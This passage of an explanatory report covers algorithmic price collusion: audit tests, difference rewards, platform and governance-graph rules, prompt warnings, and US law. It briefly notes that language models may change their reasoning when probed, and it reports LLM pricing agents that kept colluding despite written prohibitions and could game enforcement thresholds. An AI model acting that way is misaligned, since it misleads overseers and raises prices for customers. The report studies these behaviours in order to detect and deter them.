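3. **Repeat the test with random policies.** Use policies of the same form filled with random values.
4. **Rematch the agents.** Pair each agent with partners from other training runs.
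5. **Calculate the best-response gain.** Find out how much an agent could earn with the best possible policy against its original partners.
6. **Turn learning back on.** Change a cost or replace a member, and see whether the group finds its way back. This also tests whether an ascribed goal predicts how the group responds, as causal-abstraction tests require.

The order of the steps matters because a return to high prices is hard to interpret without the random baseline, and learning has to come last because it changes the policies that the other steps examine. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso ran the frozen tests on the same trained pairs and suggest using these tests before companies deploy pricing agents.

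Step 5 gives an exact answer for Q-learning tables but only an estimate for neural-network agents, for which the experimenter has to train a new challenger.

The best-response gain accounts for how the rival would react, whereas regret holds the rival's past prices fixed. Two sellers that both follow a grim trigger at a high price have high regret but no best-response gain, because any undercutting would lead to permanent punishment. If both measures are high, there is a profitable way to undercut that the sellers haven't found.

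Each test can still mislead:

| Test | False positive | False negative |
|---|---|---|
| Disturbance | The group returns only because its policies have nowhere else to settle | The frozen group doesn't return, but would have done so by learning |
| Random baseline | The random policies are unrealistically unstable, so ordinary stability looks learned | The random policies happen to favor high prices, which hides the effect of training |
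| Rematching | New partners charge the same high price only because they use the same data source | Prices fall with new partners, although the original pair reliably restores them |
| Best-response gain | A limited search finds no profitable plan, so punishment seems to protect the price | A profitable plan exists, but no realistic rival could discover it |

### Can information measures detect coordination?

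Another approach looks for patterns that exist only at the level of the group. The basic quantity is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another:

*I*(*X*; *Y*) = Σ P(*x*, *y*) log₂ [P(*x*, *y*) / (P(*x*) P(*y*))].

The result is in bits. It is zero if *X* and *Y* are independent, and one bit if both are fair coin flips that always match.

Suppose two agents each choose 0 or 1 at random, and the group succeeds in the next round if their choices differ. We need to know both choices to predict whether the group will succeed, because one alone does not improve on chance. The pair therefore carries one bit of information about the group's future that neither agent carries alone, which is called synergy. If both agents instead copied the same coin flip and the group's next result were that flip, each agent's choice would carry the same full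 bit, which is called redundancy.

Riedl's *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2025) draws on research that separates these kinds of information to study when a system has properties beyond those of its parts. For a group of language models, such a test measures whether the agents' joint behavior predicts what the group does next better than their separate behavior does. A useful baseline combines one agent's record with those of others from different runs, which keeps each agent's habits but removes any interaction between them.

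Synergy can exist without a collective objective. In the example, the agents choose at random and don't move toward success. The synergy comes from the rule that defines success. A researcher who finds synergy would still need to apply the working test.

A shared data source can cause a false positive if the test measures only mutual information between the agents. Two sellers that raise prices whenever the same cost index rises may have a full bit of mutual information without responding to each other. If the investigator can observe the index, they can avoid this error by measuring how much mutual information remains once its value is known, which in this case would be zero.

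The opposite error is also possible, because an information measure could miss the most stable form of collusion. If two sellers always charge the monopoly price, their prices have no mutual information, since there is no uncertainty to reduce. Chance patterns can also look like information when records are short, because 15 possible values for each of two current prices and one future price give 3,375 combinations.

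### Who could run these tests?

Researchers and regulators can often collect prices without a firm's cooperation, so they can screen for stable prices or sudden breaks. Comparing prices with a competitive benchmark is harder because costs are usually private. An online marketplace can see its sellers' prices and sales, but it may not know their costs or how likely their software is to choose each price. Hartline and colleagues show that an auditor can estimate these probabilities from the prices if they change slowly enough, although estimating them requires even more data.

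The regret audit lets firms keep their code private, but they have to share their pricing logs. Hartline and colleagues suggest that firms could use cryptography to prove that the program drew its prices from the recorded probabilities. Vendors of pricing software could also be required to log the cost each customer enters, which would make it harder for a program to pass because of an inflated cost estimate. Otherwise, a regulator would have to investigate what costs are reasonable in that market.

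Inspecting the code requires more access and may reveal less. Expert review is expensive and could expose trade secrets, and it is hard to predict a neural network's behavior from its code. Simulated inputs cover only a tiny share of the situations the program might face. Software can also behave differently during a test, as Volkswagen's did in emissions tests. Lee and Park raise a similar concern about language models that change their reasoning when they detect a probe.

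The full protocol has the same weakness and needs more cooperation, since the tester must have working copies of several competitors' agents. Rival firms could hardly exchange these copies without sharing sensitive information about their pricing. A regulator or an independent laboratory could hold the copies instead and report only the results. A vendor that supplies several competitors might already have all the agents it needs, but it would have a commercial reason not to find a problem.

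## How can a collective objective be steered?

Someone who wants to change a collective objective can alter the agents' rewards, learning methods, rules of interaction, or instructions. These options differ in how much knowledge they require and in how easily the agents can get around them.

### Rewards that count an agent's effect on others

Suppose 100 drivers each choose between two roads. Road A always takes 60 minutes, while road B takes as many minutes as it has drivers. If all drivers care only about their own travel time, they keep moving to B until about 60 of them use it. B is then no faster than A, and the group spends 6,000 minutes on the road. With *n* drivers on B, the total is

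*n*² + 60(100 − *n*),

which is lowest at *n* = 30, when the group spends only 5,100 minutes.

Too many drivers use B because each one ignores the delay it causes. The *n*th driver on B spends *n* minutes there and also delays each of the other *n* − 1 drivers by a minute. *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence* (Wolpert and Tumer, 1999) proposed a reward that includes such effects. Each agent receives the group's score minus the score the group would have had without that agent. Wolpert and Tumer named it the wonderful life utility, after the film, but researchers now usually call it the difference reward.

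In the road example, the score is the negative of the total travel time. A driver on B therefore gets a penalty of *n*² − (*n* − 1)² = 2*n* − 1 minutes, and a driver on A gets a penalty of 60 minutes.

| Drivers on B | Total minutes | Travel time on B | Charge for using B | Charge for using A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 5,100 | 30 | 59 | 60 |
| 31 | 5,101 | 31 | 61 | 60 |
| 60 | 6,000 | 60 | 119 | 60 |

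The 30th driver has no reason to leave B, but a 31st would do better on A, so the drivers settle at the optimum.

The method works because the term the designer subtracts doesn't depend on the agent's action, so when an agent changes its action, its reward changes by exactly as much as the group's score. This makes the group's score an exact potential for the game. The game with selfish drivers also has a potential, but it peaks with 59 or 60 drivers on B and doesn't measure anything people care about.

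Giving every driver the group's total as its reward would also favor the optimum, but drivers would find it hard to learn from. If the other 99 drivers choose their roads by tossing coins, choosing B instead of A adds about 40 minutes to the total on average, but the coin tosses typically shift the total by about 200 minutes either way. With the difference reward, a driver's penalty is 60 minutes on A and about 100 on B, give or take 10, so the same 40-minute disadvantage of B is much easier to notice.

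In *Learning Sequences of Actions in Collectives of Autonomous Agents*, Tumer, Agogino and Wolpert compared these rewards in a simulation where Q-learning agents collected tokens of different values on a grid. Agents that received only the value of their own tokens did worse than agents that moved at random, because they all went after the most valuable tokens. Agents that shared the group's total as their reward learned slowly and did worse as the group grew. Ten agents with difference rewards came close to the best possible result, and the method still worked with 100 agents.

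In a smaller example from the same paper, an agent can immediately take a token worth 10 that its partner would otherwise collect one step later. Taking it adds nothing to the group's total, so the difference reward is zero. If the agent instead goes for a token worth 5 that its partner would not reach, it receives a reward of 5, and the pair collects 15 instead of 10.

To calculate an agent's difference reward, a designer needs the formula for the group's score, a full record of what happened, and a list of which parts of that record the agent affected. For the two roads, this means the number of drivers on each and the formula for travel times. The calculation sets the agent's effects to a fixed value, such as zero, and recalculates the score, even if the resulting history could never have happened. Wolpert and Tumer emphasize that the designer therefore doesn't have to predict how the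 others would have behaved without the agent.

Difference rewards can work even when they are based on a rough guess about an agent's effects. In one simulation, routers in a communications network that received such rewards achieved better overall throughput than routers that always knew and used the shortest path.

### Which score should the group maximize?

The main risk of difference rewards is choosing the wrong target. In the earlier game where two firms choose quantities, selfish firms produce 8 units in total. Difference rewards based on the firms' joint profit would reduce this to 6, the output of a cartel, while rewards based on welfare would raise it to 12. The target can also leave out a harm. In the road example, the optimum puts 30 more cars on road A than selfish choice does. If road A runs past a school, total travel time will not include the harm from the extra traffic.

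Even with the right score, the agents may stop at an outcome that no single agent can improve but several could improve together. Wolpert and Tumer also point out that an agent can raise its own reward and the group's score while making other agents' rewards much worse.

A designer can write any reward into a robot, but people and firms already have goals, so an outsider can only add payments or penalties. Tumer and colleagues compare their method with Vickrey tolls, which charge people for the costs they impose on others. In the road example, each of the 30 drivers on B would pay a toll worth 29 minutes at the optimum. The tolls would total 870 minutes' worth, almost as much as the 900 minutes the group saves, so drivers would gain very little unless the authority gave the money back.

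The corresponding payment for firms that overcharge is damages. Garra simulated damages with the language-model agents described earlier by subtracting a penalty from the profit that each agent saw, without telling the agents about it. The penalty was a running total of the seller's recent overcharges multiplied by an estimated probability of detection, which rose with the average price over the last 25 periods. With the profit prompt, the average collusion index fell from 0.57 to 0.08, although there were only seven runs with each design.

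The formula still leaves room for agents to adapt. If both sellers keep the same price for a long time, their profits per period are as follows:

| Both sellers charge | Profit before the penalty | Penalty | Profit after the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.473 (Nash) | 0.223 | 0 | 0.223 |
| 1.65 | 0.289 | 0.020 | 0.269 |
| 1.775 | 0.322 | 0.074 | 0.248 |
| 1.925 (monopoly) | 0.337 | 0.163 | 0.174 |

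The penalty makes the monopoly price less profitable than the Nash price, but two sellers that settled at 1.65 would still earn about a fifth more than at the Nash price. Garra's agents did not settle there in 300 periods, but agents with more time might. The regulator would also need to know costs and demand to calculate the Nash and monopoly prices that the formula uses.

### Changing how the agents learn

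A regulator could also leave the rewards alone and require firms to change how their programs learn. One option is more exploration, but its effect depends on why prices are high. If the cause is outdated estimates, as in spontaneous coupling, frequent exploration corrects the estimates and prices fall. But if programs have learned to respond to price cuts, more exploration during training can raise prices further, as it did in the three-seller markets of Calvano and colleagues.

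A rule that only required more exploration could therefore backfire. To work, it would have to require programs to keep exploring after they had settled. Firms would have a reason to explore less than the rule required, because a firm loses money whenever its program tries a bad price. Competition alone would not solve this, since the firms in Conjeaud's study chose too little exploration to bring profits down to the competitive level.

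A more promising approach is to require programs to update their estimates for prices they did not charge, because this removes spontaneous coupling. The effect should last as long as the rule stays in place, since estimates for unused prices no longer become outdated. But the programs would need information about demand, and a regulator would need access to their code to check that firms followed the rule.

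It may also have little effect on programs that respond to rivals' past prices. Some of Frick's agents learned to make price cuts unprofitable even though their estimates for similar prices changed together.

Another option is to break up pairs of agents that have learned to keep prices high. Calvano and colleagues' programs lost most of their extra profit when they were paired with new partners. They relearned faster than they had learned the first time, but relearning could still take years if prices were set hourly. Occasional changes of partner could therefore keep Q-learning programs from settling on high prices.

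This would not work as well for language models, which can settle on a price after little more than a day of hourly pricing and may start at the same high price the first time they interact. Retraining programs from scratch has a similar weakness, because most training runs in these experiments led back to high prices.

Temporary interventions can have lasting effects if a group has more than one attractor. For example, a large enough committed minority can move a population to a new convention, which the other agents then have reason to keep following. But most of the pairs of trained pricing agents that Lopes de Moraes and De Losso examined had only one attractor. Pushing the price down in such a market has little lasting effect unless the agents' policies also change.

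### Platforms that reward price cuts

Rules of interaction can limit agents regardless of what they have learned. Trading halts and hard limits on losses do this in financial markets. An online marketplace can also steer agents by choosing which products buyers see.

Johnson, Rhodes and Wildenbeest (2023), in *Platform Design When Sellers Use Pricing Algorithms*, studied platform rules that show products to more buyers when their sellers cut prices. In theory, such rules can lower prices even if sellers are extremely patient and want to collude. In simulations with Q-learning programs, however, large benefits could require rules that depended on past behavior and treated sellers unequally.

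The logit market shows why past behavior might matter. A seller there that undercuts a price of 1.775 gains at most about 10 percent in that round. If the platform showed buyers only the cheaper product, and picked one at random when the prices were equal, two sellers charging 1.775 would each earn 0.276 on average. A seller that cut its price to 1.75 would get all the buyers and earn 0.548, almost twice as much.

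But the same rule makes punishment harsher, since a seller that buyers can't see earns nothing. If the rival responded by undercutting forever, a seller with a discount factor of 0.95 would lose far more in later rounds than it gained from the cut. A rule that takes past prices into account could prevent this. If the platform let the seller that cut its price keep the display for 14 rounds, as long as it didn't raise its price again, the cut would be worthwhile even if the seller earned nothing afterwards.

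The drawback is that buyers have less choice. If the platform shows only one product, its price has to fall from 1.775 to about 1.60 before buyers are as well off as they were with both products at the old price. Sellers could also move part of the price into delivery charges or reduce quality, and a rule based only on the listed price would reward them for it.

Adding a seller is a more direct change. Garra added a third seller that drew a random price between 1.43 and 1.52 each period. With the profit prompt, the two language-model agents' average price fell from 1.73 to 1.33, below the new Nash price of 1.39. An extra competitor normally lowers prices, but the Nash price fell by only 0.08, so ordinary competition explains about a fifth of the drop. The random prices may also have made it harder for the agents to settle into a stable pattern. But a regulator can rarely create a new competitor,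 and prices below the competitive level could drive sellers out of the market.

### A public list of offenses and penalties

Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, tested a more formal set of rules, which they call a governance graph. This public document lists the legal standings a firm can have, what moves it from one to another, and the consequences of each standing. Software outside the agents applies the rules and records every decision in a log that nobody can edit.

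In each market, two language-model agents chose how much to produce of two products. Lin and colleagues had found in 2024 that agents in such markets tend to divide the products between them, each making mostly the one it can produce more cheaply. Some specialization is normal even without collusion. If each agent can make one product for $40 and the other for $50, and demand is the same as in Lin and colleagues' experiment, each agent's cheaper product makes up 64 percent of its output at the Nash equilibrium.

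The enforcement software used fixed thresholds, not a language model, to look for four warning signs:

- both firms changing their output in the same direction at the same time;
- the firms' quantities staying unusually similar;
- one firm dominating a product;
- a firm concentrating on one product.

A firm that triggered the rules received a warning first. If the problem continued, the firm paid a fine of 35, 75 or 100 percent of its profit for the round, with a minimum of $200. As a last resort, the software could suspend the firm from the market for several rounds. Two clean rounds in a row earned a credit that could reduce a fine. Each round, each firm saw its own standing, the other firm's standing, and advice on how to recover.

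For penalties to deter collusion, they have to cost at least as much as collusion earns. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues write this condition as

*pS* ≥ Δπ,

where *p* is the probability that the evidence leads to a sanction, *S* is the expected cost of the sanction, and Δπ is the extra profit from colluding. If collusion brings in an extra $300 and firms have a 50 percent chance of being sanctioned, the sanction has to cost at least $600.

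The experiment compared this system with markets that had no rules and markets where the prompt only prohibited collusion. It covered three models, each paired with itself and with the others, with 90 runs in each condition. A score from 0 (no evidence of collusion) to 4 (severe) measured how much the firms had divided the market.

| | No rules | Written prohibition | Governance graph |
|---|---|---|---|
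| Average score | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs with strong or severe collusion | 71% | 69% | 24% |
| Runs with severe collusion | 50% | 44% | 6% |
| Average specialization above the Nash level | 137% | 125% | 27% |

The average score fell in all six combinations of models. The software took some action in 81 of the 90 runs, so the rules did not work by threat alone. It issued 303 warnings and 427 fines but only 12 suspensions. The firms also received repeated advice to diversify. No comparison group received this advice without fines, so we can't tell how much the fines contributed.

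A more serious problem is that the score measures the same two things that the software penalized, specialization and the dominance of one firm. Suppose the price of each product is $100 minus half the total quantity of that product, as in the experiment by Lin and colleagues, and each firm makes 25 units of both products. Neither firm specializes or dominates, so the score is 0. Yet the price is $75, compared with about $63 at the Nash equilibrium, and each firm earns $1,500 per round instead of about $1,444. The software might detect that the firms' quantities were too similar, but the firms could vary them a little.

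Fixed thresholds leave similar gaps. One condition for relief from penalties was a concentration index of 0.65 or less. With the costs above, the firms could meet this condition while each made 77 percent of one product and 23 percent of the other, which would still count as strong collusion under the outcome score. The check on specialization might catch this, but each added threshold is one more for agents to work around. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that agents might learn to game the thresholds and suggest testing the rules against agents that try to.

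Total profit was about 16 percent lower with the governance graph than without rules, but the fines caused part of this drop. The experiment is therefore good evidence that enforced rules can break up a visible division of the market, but weaker evidence that customers end up paying less.

### Can a prompt tell agents not to collude?

The written prohibition in the same experiment described and banned collusion, market division and output restriction, and stated that the firms' decisions might be monitored. It had almost no effect on average, but scores moved in different directions for different models. Grok-4 Fast's score fell from 3.20 to 2.40, while GPT-5 Mini's rose from 2.93 to 3.60. Each model had 15 runs under each set of rules, so some of this variation may be chance, but a regulator could not assume that the same text would work for every model.

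A shorter warning worked better in Garra's pricing experiment, where agents were told that an antitrust regulator was monitoring the market and that sustained high prices could lead to penalties. With the profit prompt, the average collusion index fell from 0.57 to 0.24, but prices stayed above the Nash level in six of the seven runs. The hidden penalty reduced prices further, although the agents received no warning.

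Replacing the profit prompt with the undercutting prompt lowered prices about twice as much as adding the warning did. Without any intervention, agents with the undercutting prompt had an average index of −0.17. But firms write these prompts themselves, and they earned more with the profit prompt. A firm could also include a required warning and then add other instructions that weaken its effect.

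What the agents write is a poor guide to whether a warning worked. Garra reports that sentences about price wars were less common after the warning, at 503 compared with 1,610 without any intervention. But the larger figure appears to come from three times as many runs, so the number of such sentences per run hardly changed.

Both experiments suggest that a prompt can influence agents but can't force them to comply. The agents receive the warning along with their past profits, and if high prices keep earning more and no penalty follows, they have little reason to take the warning seriously. A prompt is still easy to add and change, so it may be useful alongside a penalty that software enforces separately.

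### Why competition law misses independent learning

Two programs that learn separately never make the agreement needed to prove price fixing under US law, and their owners may not even know each other. A remedy is also hard to find, because a court can order competitors to stop exchanging confidential information but can hardly order a seller to ignore its rivals' public prices, which firms need to know to compete.

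California has gone further than most states in regulating pricing algorithms. Governor Newsom signed AB 325 on October 6, 2025, to take effect on January 1, 2026 (Pillsbury, 2025). It amends the Cartwright Act, the state's main antitrust law. The bill defines a common pricing algorithm as any method that two or more persons use and that relies on competitor data to influence a price (Troutman Pepper Locke, *Algorithmic Accountability*).

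The quoted definition isn't limited to confidential data, so it could cover two shops that license the same program, even if the program reads only public prices. But using such a program isn't enough to break the law. The text published by the California Legislature prohibits using or distributing a common pricing algorithm as part of a contract, a combination in the form of a trust, or a conspiracy to restrain trade. A separate provision prohibits coercing someone to adopt a price the algorithm recommends.

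California's AB 325 would not cover two Q-learning programs that reach high prices on their own, because they involve neither an agreement nor coercion. According to a statement quoted in Paul, Weiss' *California Restricts Use of Common Pricing Algorithms*, the law also does not affect businesses that use their own proprietary pricing tools. This could give firms a reason to replace shared software with separate learning programs. That would remove one route to coordination, but the separate programs might still learn to charge high prices.

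Accounts differ on how much the law changes. The official digest, reproduced by CalMatters, says the coercion provision expands what the Cartwright Act prohibits. Mondaq's *California Passes Broad Limits on Common Pricing Algorithms* (2025) suggests that the law may not cover anything new in practice. *AB 325 and SB 763*, by Adams James, Ohana and Smith, describes the prohibited conduct as unchanged and emphasizes that the law makes it easier to bring a case.

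That procedural change could matter for algorithmic pricing. The law firm Paul, Weiss explains that a complaint about an illegal agreement no longer has to include facts that tend to rule out independent action. Plaintiffs who know only that two firms' prices rose together may therefore get far enough to demand pricing logs or code, which could help show how the programs set prices. They would still have to prove an agreement to win.

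New York's law on rent algorithms, A1417B, is narrower. It covers residential property and targets software that gathers information from several landlords and recommends rents to them. It would probably not cover a landlord whose own program learned from that landlord's profits and publicly advertised rents.

The federal Preventing Algorithmic Collusion bill, which Senator Amy Klobuchar introduced in January 2025, would prohibit pricing algorithms that use competitors' nonpublic data, but not those that use only public prices. It would also let antitrust enforcers audit pricing algorithms, which could help them find independent learning even where the resulting prices were legal.

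A law that covered independent learners would have to regulate what pricing programs do, whether or not their owners agreed to anything. It could, for example, limit regret or ban programs that punish price cuts. A limit on regret would also catch firms whose software merely performed poorly. A ban on punishment would miss high prices that persist because no program has learned to undercut them. Banning all responses to a rival's price would be too broad, because matching a competitor's price cut is a normal part of competition.
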